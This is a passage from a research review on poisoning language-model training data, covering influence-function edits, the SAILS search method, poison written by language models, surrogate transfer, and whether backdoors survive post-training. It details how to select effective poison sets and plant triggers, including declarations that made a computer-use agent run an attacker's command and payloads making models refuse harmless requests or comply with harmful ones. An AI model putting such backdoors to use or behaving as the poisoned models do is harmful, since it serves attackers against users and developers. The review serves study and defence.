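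In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to edit existing training examples instead of adding new ones. The formula covers this because an edit amounts to moving weight from the old version of an example to the new one. For an image classifier, they slightly changed 100 of the 45,000 training images, choosing those with the most useful influence. This raised the probability of their chosen label for a test image in all 2,000 experiments, and the share in which that label was the model's first choice rose from 10% to 37%.

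The method barely worked on language. The researchers tried to make a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple stories, predict one animal's name where it would normally predict another's. They altered 100 documents, changing about 10% of the tokens in each. The chosen animal's probability rose more than other animals' did, but it exceeded the original animal's in only about 0.1% of the places they tested.

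Even these results came from favourable conditions, because Rosser and colleagues retrained the language model on the edited data for only the last 1,000 steps of training. In the image experiments, the effect generally shrank as they retrained for longer. In small models trained on ciphers, the edits mostly amplified tendencies the model already had and could not overcome a confident answer. The researchers acknowledge that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining.

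Influence functions may be more useful for choosing which examples to alter than for computing the alterations. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their effect on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then tested interventions on 1,600 of these examples in four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight changed the models' behavior no more reliably than doing the same to random examples, even though influence functions describe the effect of changing an example's weight.

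Replacing the answers in the same examples with stock refusals made the 7-billion-parameter model decline more unanswerable questions. It originally declined 47% of them. That rose to 50% when the researchers replaced the answers in random examples, and to 60–63% when they replaced the answers in influence-selected examples.

The researchers also tried replacing answers so that the model would comply with requests it should refuse, though this wasn't a poisoning study. On one safety test, the score fell from 84% to 42% with the most effective selection and to 63% with a random one. On another, the two selections gave almost equal scores, at 33% and 35%. The advantage of influence scores over random selection thus depends on what the attacker wants to change.

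*Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC scores often fail to trace a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour to the poison that caused it, which is another reason for caution.

### Why optimized text looks strange

All these methods score a text by its effect on the parameters. The objective doesn't measure grammar, so the search keeps a nonsensical token if it improves the match even slightly. The poison in *Winter Soldier* is mostly a jumble of unrelated words and fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf quality classifier on it, and every poisoned text was classified as low quality. They conclude that a developer could easily filter out the poison.

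Wallace and colleagues produced poison that was harder to spot, because each example was a short sentence with only some of its words replaced by the search. They ranked 6,970 training examples by perplexity, most surprising first, and found 18 of the 50 poisoned ones in the first 622, or about 9%. That is four times as many as a random check would find, but it leaves most of the poison in place. Ordinary film reviews also contain many odd sentences, which rank high too.

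They did better by looking for training examples that a model represents similarly to sentences containing the trigger. They found 42 of the 50 after inspecting 1,555 examples this way, but the method works only if the developer already knows the trigger.

An attacker could limit the search to fluent text, but this leaves fewer options and probably a weaker match. Rewriting web text with a language model before training might hinder the attacker more than any filter. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-type poison, and poison that depends on an exact sequence of tokens seems at least as fragile. None of the gradient studies tested whether their poison survives rewriting.

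### From a small surrogate to a large victim

An outsider can't compute gradients on the model behind ChatGPT, so they have to compute the poison on a surrogate model, which will usually be smaller. Bouaziz and colleagues tried every pairing of their three model sizes and report that poison transferred between them. But it worked better on small victims when it came from larger surrogates, and most attackers would need poison from a small surrogate to work on a larger victim.

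The evidence for that pattern is also thin. For the 135-million victim, the p-values were 8 × 10⁻⁴ with a surrogate of the same size, 2 × 10⁻⁷ with the 360-million surrogate and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with the 1.4-billion one. These large differences come from only four secrets, each one token long. The p-values correspond to one, two and three of the four responses being in the model's top 10, so a different choice of secrets could easily have changed the order.

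Luo and colleagues found better evidence for transfer from small models to large ones, though only for choosing which examples to poison. About 42% of the top-ranked examples for a 1-billion-parameter model were also top-ranked for the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the overlap among the bottom-ranked examples was about 50%. When they used the small model's ranking to choose which answers to replace in the training data for the larger model and for two models from other families, the effect was generally still well above that of a random choice. The effect varied a good deal, and was sometimes larger than when they used the poisoned model's own ranking.

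In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, which did not study attacks, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether data that helped or hurt a small language model did the same to a model with 760 million parameters. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less computation, closely followed those of the larger model, even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The losses of a 40-million-parameter model, trained with 370 times less computation, matched poorly on two of the six test sets.

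If a 175-fold gap in compute also worked at a much larger scale, an attacker who wanted to imitate a Chinchilla-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need a surrogate with about 76 billion. Open-weight models of that size exist, so the attacker wouldn't have to train one. But Khaddaj and colleagues swapped entire datasets, such as Wikipedia for another source, and the effect of a few hundred tuned documents may be far less consistent across model sizes. They also tested how well small image models could predict the effect of individual training examples on large ones. The small models were nearly as good as the large model itself, but on ImageNet even the large model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.21 with the actual effects.

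The largest models attacked in any of these transfer tests were poisoned during fine-tuning. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that poison optimized on a 7-billion-parameter model also weakened the safety training of 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, including after a quality filter. The 70-billion result is less impressive when the poison was mixed with clean data and not filtered. In that test, harmfulness rose from 1.1 to 2.1 on a five-point scale, while clean data alone had raised it from 1.1 to 2.3 in the 7-billion model.

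### Obstacles at the scale of a commercial model

Memory is the most obvious difficulty. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so a trillion-parameter model's gradient takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Gradient matching needs one gradient for the attacker's goal and another for the poison, and then differentiates through the second. This is feasible for an organization with a large computing cluster but not for a hobbyist. Simpler formulas may reduce the computation needed to choose examples. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple first-order approximations matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster.

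The attacker also can't know when in training the victim will see the poison. A match computed on a fully trained surrogate may not hold early in pretraining, when the victim's parameters are still close to random. Bouaziz and colleagues scattered the poison at random and it still worked, which suggests that the attack can succeed without control over timing. But they included repeated copies, which gave each text several chances to appear at a point in training when it would be effective. Many developers remove duplicates from their data, which would remove this advantage.

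The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is probably a harder problem. An attacker optimizes a sequence of tokens but can publish only text. A victim with a different tokenizer may split that text differently and train on a sequence the attacker never tested. This can happen even with the right tokenizer, since turning tokens into text and back doesn't always give the original sequence. Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's tokenizer, and they warn that the poison may not transfer to other tokenizers. OpenAI has published some of its tokenizers, which makes the assumption more plausible.

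Rosser and colleagues tested transfer between two image network architectures and found that it was weak and worked better in one direction than in the other. Neither they nor Bouaziz and colleagues tested a pair as different as a dense surrogate and a mixture-of-experts victim like Kimi K3. Training the victim on a document would mainly change the experts that processed it, and a dense surrogate has no equivalent of these.

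The largest model attacked in these studies of computed pretraining poison had 1.4 billion parameters, whereas plain poison has worked on a model with 24 billion. An attacker who can get plain poison into the training data has little reason to compute disguised poison, which is weaker and takes more work. That would change if developers became good at catching examples that contain both the trigger and the payload. The attacker would then need optimized text that looks far more natural than the poison in *Winter Soldier*.

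## Searching for effective poison by trial, and having language models write it

Gradients only estimate how well a poison set will work. An attacker who can train the victim model, or a close copy of it, can instead test poison sets one after another and keep the most successful. This needs no access to the model's parameters, so it also works through a company's fine-tuning service. The drawback is that each trial, called an oracle query, requires a complete training run.

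*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAILS, a search method that needs only a few hundred to a few thousand fine-tuning runs. It found poison that worked several times as often as randomly chosen examples, including on a model with a trillion parameters. Language models can also write the poison, which saves the attacker work but has not so far made attacks much stronger.

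### How much the choice of examples matters

Researchers usually pick poisoned examples at random from a pool of candidates. To test how much the choice of examples matters, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to show one of three payloads when a fixed trigger phrase appeared. The payloads were refusing a harmless request, answering with a destructive computer command, and agreeing to a harmful request. Across these three attacks, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were in the poison set, with the model, clean data, trigger, payload and number of poisoned examples held fixed.

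The poison sets contained only two to nine examples. The researchers deliberately used the smallest sets that had a noticeable effect, because the choice of examples matters most at that size. When they tried different sizes in their larger training runs, sets of four or fewer never worked, and success rose sharply above four. An attacker who can supply a hundred examples is probably far past this threshold and would gain less from choosing them well.

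Still, the result matters for testing defences, because a defence that stops random poison may not stop the best poison of the same size. Muhamed and colleagues argue that any claim about a model's vulnerability should state how hard the attacker searched.

Earlier research had tested this kind of search on image classifiers. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained a classifier on a poison set, kept the examples that the model tended to learn and then forget, and replaced the rest with new random examples. The final sets matched the success of random sets with only 47% to 75% as many examples. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) warns that examples that suit one attack may not suit another. The Llama experiments support this, since the ten examples most typical of the best refusal sets did not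 appear among the best examples for the computer command, although both came from the same pool.

### Why the best examples don't make the best set

There are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from a pool of 900. At 40 minutes per training run, testing them all would take one processor nearly 80 quadrillion years.

An obvious shortcut is to score each of the 900 examples separately, for instance with influence functions, and take the nine with the highest scores. This assumes that their effects simply add up. Let zᵢ be 1 if example i is in the set S and 0 if it is not. The success of the set is then

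R(S) = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

where c is a constant, aᵢ is the effect of example i alone, bᵢⱼ is what examples i and j gain or lose by being together, and the dots stand for the effects of larger groups. Adding up individual scores ignores everything after the first sum. It therefore misses redundancy, where two examples teach the model the same thing and b is negative, and complementarity, where they achieve more together than separately and b is positive.

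Suppose the marmalade prankster can plant only two chats. On their own, a chat about marmalade on toast and one about marmalade on crumpets each have a success rate of 30%, and one about glazing a ham with marmalade has a rate of 10%. Toast and crumpets together reach only 35% because they are so alike. Toast and ham together reach 60% because the model learns that the rest of the recipe doesn't matter. If the prankster chose the two chats with the highest individual success rates, they would plant toast and crumpets and miss the better pair.

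Muhamed and colleagues found interactions at least this strong. They built a refusal set one example at a time, testing every possible addition at each step. Its success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the best one reached 0%.

Influence scores were also inaccurate for single examples. For all three payloads, a popular influence method called TRAK ranked a different example first than the one that worked best. For harmful requests, its ranking was slightly worse than random, with a correlation of −0.17. More accurate influence estimates could correct these errors, but they would still miss the interactions.

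Searching a larger pool with a flawed score can even weaken the attack. In a model with 360 million parameters, the researchers expanded the pool from 900 examples to 50,000. The sets chosen with TRAK then had higher scores, but the attack success rate fell from 36% to 16%, probably because a larger pool contains more examples that score highly by mistake, and a search for the highest scores selects them.

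### Predicting which sets are worth a training run

SAILS scores whole sets. It begins by fine-tuning the victim on about 500 random poison sets, one at a time, and measuring the results. A small language model then learns to predict these results from the text of each set. The search continues in rounds, each with four steps:

1. **Propose.** Draw about 500,000 new sets at random.
2. **Score.** Use the predictor to estimate how well each would work, which takes minutes.
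3. **Audit.** Fine-tune the victim on ten of them, mostly those with the highest scores but also a few random ones, and measure the real results.
4. **Refine.** Add these results to the predictor's training data and retrain it.

At the end, SAILS returns the set with the best measured result, so the predictor only decides which sets get a trial.

The predictor estimates the victim's loss on the payload rather than the attack success rate. For the refusal payload, 82% of random sets had a success rate of exactly 0%, but the loss still shows which of them came close to working.

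Retraining matters because the audit covers only the ten top-ranked sets in 500,000. The chance that any of the 500 initial random sets would rank that highly is about 1%, so without retraining, the predictor would have to score sets unlike almost all of those it was trained on. For the same number of oracle queries, refining the predictor on audited sets gave a success rate 3 to 8 percentage points higher than training it on more random sets.

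### What the shortlist can miss

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much SAILS can lose by auditing only a shortlist. Let R(S) be a set's real success and R̂(S) the predicted success. Let S_best be the best of all the proposed sets, A the shortlist, and S_out the best set on the shortlist. The gap between the two, or shortlist regret, satisfies

R(S_best) − R(S_out) ≤ [R(S_best) − R̂(S_best)]₊ + min over S in A of [R̂(S) − R(S)]₊,

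where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In words, the loss is at most the amount by which the predictor underrated the best set, plus the smallest amount by which it overrated any set on the shortlist.

The proof is short. If S_best is on the shortlist, the audit finds it and nothing is lost. If it isn't, every set S on the shortlist must have a predicted score at least as high as that of S_best. Now split the gap between S_best and any such S into three parts:

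R(S_best) − R(S) = [R(S_best) − R̂(S_best)] + [R̂(S_best) − R̂(S)] + [R̂(S) − R(S)].

The middle part is zero or negative, so dropping it cannot make the total smaller. Since S_out is at least as good as S, the regret is no more than the first part plus the last. This is true for every set S on the shortlist, including the one the predictor overrated least.

For example, suppose the best proposed set would succeed 80% of the time, but the predictor gives it 65% and it misses the shortlist. The three shortlisted sets have predicted success rates of 90%, 75% and 70%, and real rates of 40%, 70% and 50%. The predictor underrated the best set by 15 points and overrated the other three by 50, 5 and 20 points. The bound is therefore 15 + 5 = 20 points. The real loss is 10 points, because the audit picks the set with the 70% real success rate. The large error in the 90% prediction only wasted one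 query.

If every prediction is within η of the truth, the regret is at most 2η. But this bound is relative only to the best *proposed* set. The half a million proposed sets are about 0.002% of the ways to choose four examples from 900, and a much stronger set might be among the rest. Nobody knows the prediction errors in advance, either. The theorem therefore gives a reason to audit a shortlist but doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

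### Results with equal numbers of training runs

The table shows attack success rates in the smaller Llama experiments. Every method had 1,500 oracle queries.

| Method | Refusing | Computer command | Agreeing to harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Best influence method | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
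| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The paper's abstract reports that SAILS beats influence methods by 30 percentage points, but SAILS used 1,500 queries and the influence methods used 10. With equal budgets, the advantage is 21 points. The 77% figure also uses the best version of SAILS for each payload. Two versions that used the same search procedure throughout each averaged 72–73%, still well ahead of the influence methods.

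The influence method used the victim model's gradients, but on average it did no better than trying 1,500 random sets. An attacker who can do that many training runs gains little from access to the model's internals.

With only a few queries, learning a predictor isn't worthwhile. In the 360-million-parameter model, TRAK did best with 10 queries, but random search overtook it before 100. SAILS did best at intermediate numbers of queries, reaching 68% after about 370, while random search levelled off at about 45%. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better poison, rewarding it according to the victim's measured loss. This reached 74% but needed about 6,500 queries.

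The advantage over random search varied between tasks. One test tried to make a shopping agent with 4 billion parameters buy a particular expensive pair of trainers whenever the user asked for trainers. Each poison set contained two shopping sessions. At least half of the 750 random sets had no effect, but the best reached 84%, close to the 91% for the set that the learned predictor found. In a test where the victim translated requests into computer commands, SAILS reached 67%, compared with 47% for the best of 1,200 random sets.

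### Longer training, other models and a trillion parameters

The smaller Llama runs took about 3 minutes each. The larger ones used up to ten times as much clean data, made twice as many passes through it, and took 40 minutes each. Muhamed and colleagues trained the predictor only on small runs, used it to rank poison sets for the larger ones, and made the final choice with about ten large runs.

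| Method | Refusing | Computer command | Agreeing to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 20% | 29% | 34% |
| Best of 120 random sets | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| Best TRAK search | 48% | 43% | 56% |
| SAILS, trained on small runs | 80% | 69% | 58% |

The 120 random sets used about as much computing time as SAILS did in total. SAILS barely beat TRAK for harmful requests, but for the other two payloads, what worked in small runs clearly also worked in the larger ones. The small and larger runs poisoned the same 8-billion-parameter model, so this is evidence about longer training on more data, not about larger models.

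Transfer to other models was much weaker. The researchers took ten poison sets that SAILS had chosen for Llama-3-8B and ten random ones, and tried them on nine other models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, five of them Llama models and four from different families. The best SAILS set beat the best random set on six of the nine models for refusals, four for the computer command and six for harmful requests.

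That is 16 wins out of 27, and 27 coin tosses would produce at least 16 heads about 22% of the time. Some wins were also tiny. The comparison used the loss on the payload, so a win doesn't mean the attack worked. Finding the best of ten sets for a particular victim takes ten queries on that victim, which an outsider may not be able to make.

The largest test used Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. The team fine-tuned it through a commercial service that let them upload training data and query the resulting model but not see gradients. The payload was the refusal, and each training set contained two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. Random pairs of poisoned examples averaged a 16% success rate, and the best of 200 pairs reached 46%. SAILS reached 72% with 200 queries.

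The success rate varied by about 7 points between random seeds. The 72% is also slightly inflated, because after the 200 queries the team tried ten more sets and reported the highest score on the test questions. These two effects probably can't account for the full lead over random search. The result is good evidence that search by trial can work on a model with a trillion parameters, at least for one simple payload in a very small fine-tuning set.

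### Tiny datasets and many passes

The Llama experiments used only 100 to about 1,000 clean examples and trained the model on them 50 or 100 times, so a handful of poisoned examples had many chances to take effect. Kimi-K2.5 trained on its 202 examples ten times.

When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data in the smaller Llama experiments but kept the chosen poison sets, the attack success rate fell to 0% for all three payloads. This seems to contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that extra clean data hardly matters, but an unusual training method may explain the difference.

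These experiments used full-batch training, which updates the model's parameters once per pass, using the average gradient of the entire dataset. The researchers chose this method because it makes the result of each poison set reproducible, but it also means that doubling the clean data halves the poison's weight in every update. Ordinary training uses mini-batches, and in a batch of 32 a poisoned example has a weight of 1/32 however large the dataset is. When the researchers doubled the clean data and trained with mini-batches of 32, the attack success rate varied widely between random seeds and was as high as 71% with some.

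Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the randomness of mini-batches preserves some of the backdoor. But they kept the number of passes the same, so mini-batch training also took more gradient steps, about 650 instead of 50 for the refusal payload with doubled data. If a backdoor depends on the number of gradient steps on poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues guess, the extra steps could explain why it survived. Either way, the 0% result offers little reassurance to a developer who uses mini-batches, and the 71% result shows that the attack can survive but not that it reliably does.

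SAILS also searched only for stronger poison and did not try to make it harder to detect. Every example in a Llama poison set openly paired the same trigger with the same answer, and the team did not test whether data filters or backdoor detectors would catch these examples.

### Poison written by a language model

The candidates for most of these sets came from existing collections of instructions. The team also had Claude Sonnet 4 write new candidates, but the best sets generally came from the existing collections. Sets that Claude wrote as a group did much better than sets assembled from examples it had written separately, as one would expect if the examples interact.

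Other researchers have had a language model write the poisoned examples without searching for the most effective set. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method, AutoPoison, in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer ordinary instructions in a way that showed the payload, then paired its answers with the original instructions. One payload was to mention a particular brand and another was to refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse, and neither needed a trigger.

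The AutoPoison experiments fine-tuned models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on 52,000 examples, 1% to 10% of them poisoned. A simple handmade version, used for comparison, inserted the brand name at a random place in existing answers or replaced the answers with a stock refusal. The poisoned answers written by a language model made the fine-tuned models mention the brand more often than the handmade ones did. They also read more naturally, with a perplexity of 4.9, compared with 7.4 for the handmade brand answers and 3.9 for clean answers.

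The refusal results are harder to interpret because the researchers counted only refusals that gave a reason. The handmade poison used a stock refusal that never gave one, so it could hardly have done well. Larger models learned to mention the brand more readily, but the middle-sized of the three models learned to refuse fastest. A much smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, wrote brand poison that worked about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. An attacker therefore doesn't need a leading model, or a company's permission to use one, to write poison.

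*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process. Its AI agent invents a natural-sounding trigger, writes the poisoned examples, criticizes and revises them for up to three rounds, and starts the fine-tuning. The table compares AutoBackdoor with four handmade backdoor attacks, all with 100 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones.

| Payload | Victim model | Handmade attacks | AutoBackdoor |
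|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a brand | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77–98% | 89% |
| Recommending a brand | Mistral, 7 billion | 86–99% | 93% |
| Recommending a brand | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 76–92% | 82% |
| Stating a false claim | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97–100% | 95% |
| Stating a false claim | Mistral, 7 billion | 96–100% | 100% |
| Stating a false claim | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 47–88% | 44% |

Each test used only about 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. AutoBackdoor is roughly as strong as the handmade attacks. According to the paper's text, it beat two of them at planting the false claim in Qwen 2.5, but the paper's figures put it below all four. An unpoisoned model would also recommend a famous brand some of the time, so some of the success in the first three rows may not come from the poison.

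The clearest gain is in fluency. When GPT-4 rated how natural the poisoned examples looked, AutoBackdoor scored the maximum of 5 in every test, while the handmade attacks scored between 2 and 3.7. GPT-4 flagged 5–8% of AutoBackdoor's prompts as poisoned, compared with 40–70% for the subtler handmade attacks and nearly 100% for the crudest. These results probably overstate how well the poison would evade other detectors, because AutoBackdoor's agent had already revised or discarded anything that a language model flagged as suspicious, and the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, which is related to GPT-4.

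Automation also saves labour. A whole attack with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes, including the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also uploaded poisoned examples from the agent to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With GPT-4o mini, the attack's success rate was 47% with 10 poisoned examples and 98% with 100. With GPT-4o, they reported a rate of nearly 100% with 200 examples.

A more complicated payload was much harder to plant, even with an agent writing the poison. The researchers tried to make a model with 14 billion parameters write favourable reviews of scientific papers that contained a trigger. When they taught it to review papers first and poisoned it afterwards, the attack success rate was 8% with a tenth of the data poisoned and 56% with half. Training it on clean and poisoned reviews together worked even less well. Further fine-tuning as a defence reduced the success rate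 of the two-stage attack to 0% at every dose.

### Who can train the victim hundreds of times?

Searching by trial requires training the victim model repeatedly. A customer of a fine-tuning service can do this but has little reason to, since they control the whole dataset and could add a hundred poisoned examples instead of searching for the best two. The search would be more useful to a contractor who can slip only a few examples into a company's training data, but the contractor can't run the company's training.

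The obstacle is far greater for pretraining, because nobody outside the laboratory that makes a leading model can repeat its pretraining even once, and 200 queries would require repeating it 200 times. Muhamed and colleagues leave tests on pretraining to future work.

The attacker can search for effective poison on a surrogate model. This is most plausible when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, because the attacker can start from the same model and has to guess only the company's clean data and training settings. The transfer from small Llama runs to larger ones suggests that the guess needn't be exact. The experiment with doubled data suggests that a poison set that is barely large enough can fail if the guess is wrong, but the attacker could allow for this by adding a few more examples.

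If the victim is a closed model, or the attack is on pretraining, the surrogate has to be a different and usually much smaller model. The 16 wins out of 27 only weakly support searching this way. Xia and colleagues got better results with image classifiers, where the chosen examples still reduced the poison needed by 9% to 59% when they changed the architecture or training settings. But those classifiers all learned the same small set of categories from the same images, whereas someone attacking pretraining knows much less about the victim's data.

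Research on choosing ordinary training data is also mixed. Khaddaj and colleagues bridged the 175-fold gap in computation when swapping whole datasets. When they used small models to select the most useful data from a large collection, which is closer to choosing poison, the benefit began to shrink once the small models used about a quarter of the large model's computation, although it stayed well above the benefit of random selection. At the Chinchilla ratio, a fourfold gap in computation means half as many parameters. To keep the full benefit against a trillion-parameter victim, an attacker might therefore need a surrogate with about 500 billion parameters.

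The surrogate's training settings matter as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 versions of pretraining data on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. For one pair of datasets, a slight increase in the learning rate was enough to reverse which was better for the same small model. They explain this by adding a curvature term to the one-step approximation used in gradient matching. The change in test loss is

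ΔL ≈ −η (g_test · g_train) + ½η² (g_train · H g_train),

where η is again the learning rate, g_test is the gradient of the test loss and H is the curvature of that loss. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can become large enough to change the ranking.

Their remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. The rankings from a model with 125 million parameters then had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those from a carefully tuned model with 1 billion. An attacker could try this too, but the experiment ranked whole datasets by general quality. At such a low learning rate, a few poisoned documents might have too little effect for the attacker to tell which ones work.

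For a simple pretraining backdoor, the search may not be worthwhile. If it halved the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, the attacker would save 125 documents but would need hundreds of training runs to do it. Hu and colleagues used documents written by a language model to plant a command in agents, and a few thousand of those documents had only a weak effect, so the search could matter more there. Nobody has tested whether a better choice of documents would make that attack stronger.

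## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Developers post-train language models before deploying them, and each stage of post-training changes the parameters that hold any planted behaviour. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in pretraining is a fair measure of the danger only to the extent that the backdoor survives post-training. Much of the dispute over large models is therefore about whether backdoors survive, and experiments have found both outcomes.

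### The first tests

The best-known early study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and others. They fine-tuned a Claude model to have one of two backdoors, which made it write insecure code or repeat a hostile phrase. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard post-training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour worked best against the backdoors, particularly in smaller models.

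This showed that safety training can fail to remove an established backdoor. But Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubted that a real attacker would have such access, so they poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then applied clean fine-tuning and preference training, but no reinforcement learning.

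| Payload | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the preceding text, which may be private | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handmade attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent effect |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

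The team called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. The backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not meet even this low standard. Safety training targets this behaviour directly, so it probably taught the model to do the opposite on very similar inputs.

That backdoor did have some effect, as the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. The researchers suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. A more capable model might therefore have kept the backdoor.

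The team also tested the gibberish payload at lower doses. A poison rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or a million tokens of poison. Larger models were more likely to leak the preceding text, but the other payloads' effects showed no clear trend with model size.

### How clean training weakens a backdoor

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia faded at different speeds under further clean pretraining. They compared three that had each reached almost 100% success with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. A high success rate straight after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

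In a real attack, the model may not see much clean pretraining data after the last poisoned document, so the backdoor has little time to fade. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through 260 billion tokens, the last one appears, on average, about a billion tokens before the end. Post-training is then a harder test of whether the backdoor survives than the rest of pretraining.

The team ran only a rough version of that test. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, because the planted behaviour was to switch from English to German. The attack success rate dropped almost to zero in 250 gradient steps, whether or not they had first used 52,000 ordinary examples to teach the model to follow instructions.

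These examples directly contradicted the payload, as did those in the similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Safety training may do the same by accident if the payload is to answer harmful requests. Ordinary post-training data contains little that would contradict a link between a strange trigger and gibberish, which may be why gibberish survived in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

Unrelated data can also erase a backdoor if there is enough of it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and then trained it on 100,000 harmless ones, the attack success rate fell close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used.

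### A backdoor that survived three stages

The most complete test is the agent study by Hu and colleagues. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then turned each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer, using only clean data:

1. **Fine-tuning** on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a command line.
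2. **Preference training** on 9,369 pairs of answers, to make the model safer.
3. **Reinforcement learning** on 200 command-line tasks that software could check automatically.

The payload was a fixed command that would run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained the command. They also used a language model to check a sample of these answers, and it rated more than 90% of the commands as usable without changes.

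One kind of trigger was a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that would appear naturally in requests from a particular target. The backdoor responded to versions of the ordinary trigger that were not in the poisoned data about as often as to those that were.

They also tried two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which the trigger appeared and the assistant answered with the command. Declarations were ordinary prose that stated the rule. In the marmalade example, a demonstration would be a chat in which the assistant responds to a mention of marmalade with the weather in Lisbon. A declaration would be a page from a style guide saying that answers about marmalade should end with the weather in Lisbon.

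Declarations worked far better. In the 4-billion-parameter model, after all three stages, they gave a pass@32 rate of 92.7% with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one, while demonstrations gave 3.2% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a way of responding in a conversation from demonstrations, and that later training on conversations can replace it. They suggest it learns something more like a fact from declarations, which clean examples of computer use don't contradict. This explanation is plausible, but the declarations were also more varied in style, which may have helped.

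Post-training mostly made the planted behaviour appear more often rather than removing it. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, the average pass@32 rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the format of the agent's conversations, so it rarely produced the command even if it had learned the rule. With the rare trigger, the rate before fine-tuning was 0.4%, so a developer who tested the model at that stage might have found nothing even if they knew the trigger.

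Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor either. The poisoned models matched clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks. They produced the payload in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was absent, and clean models never produced it.

### One answer or thirty-two

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command, not how often the agent obeyed the trigger. Pass@1 is the share of individual answers that contained the command, so it corresponds to the ordinary attack success rate. The table gives both for models poisoned with declarations, after all post-training. Brackets show the range across three random seeds.

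| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

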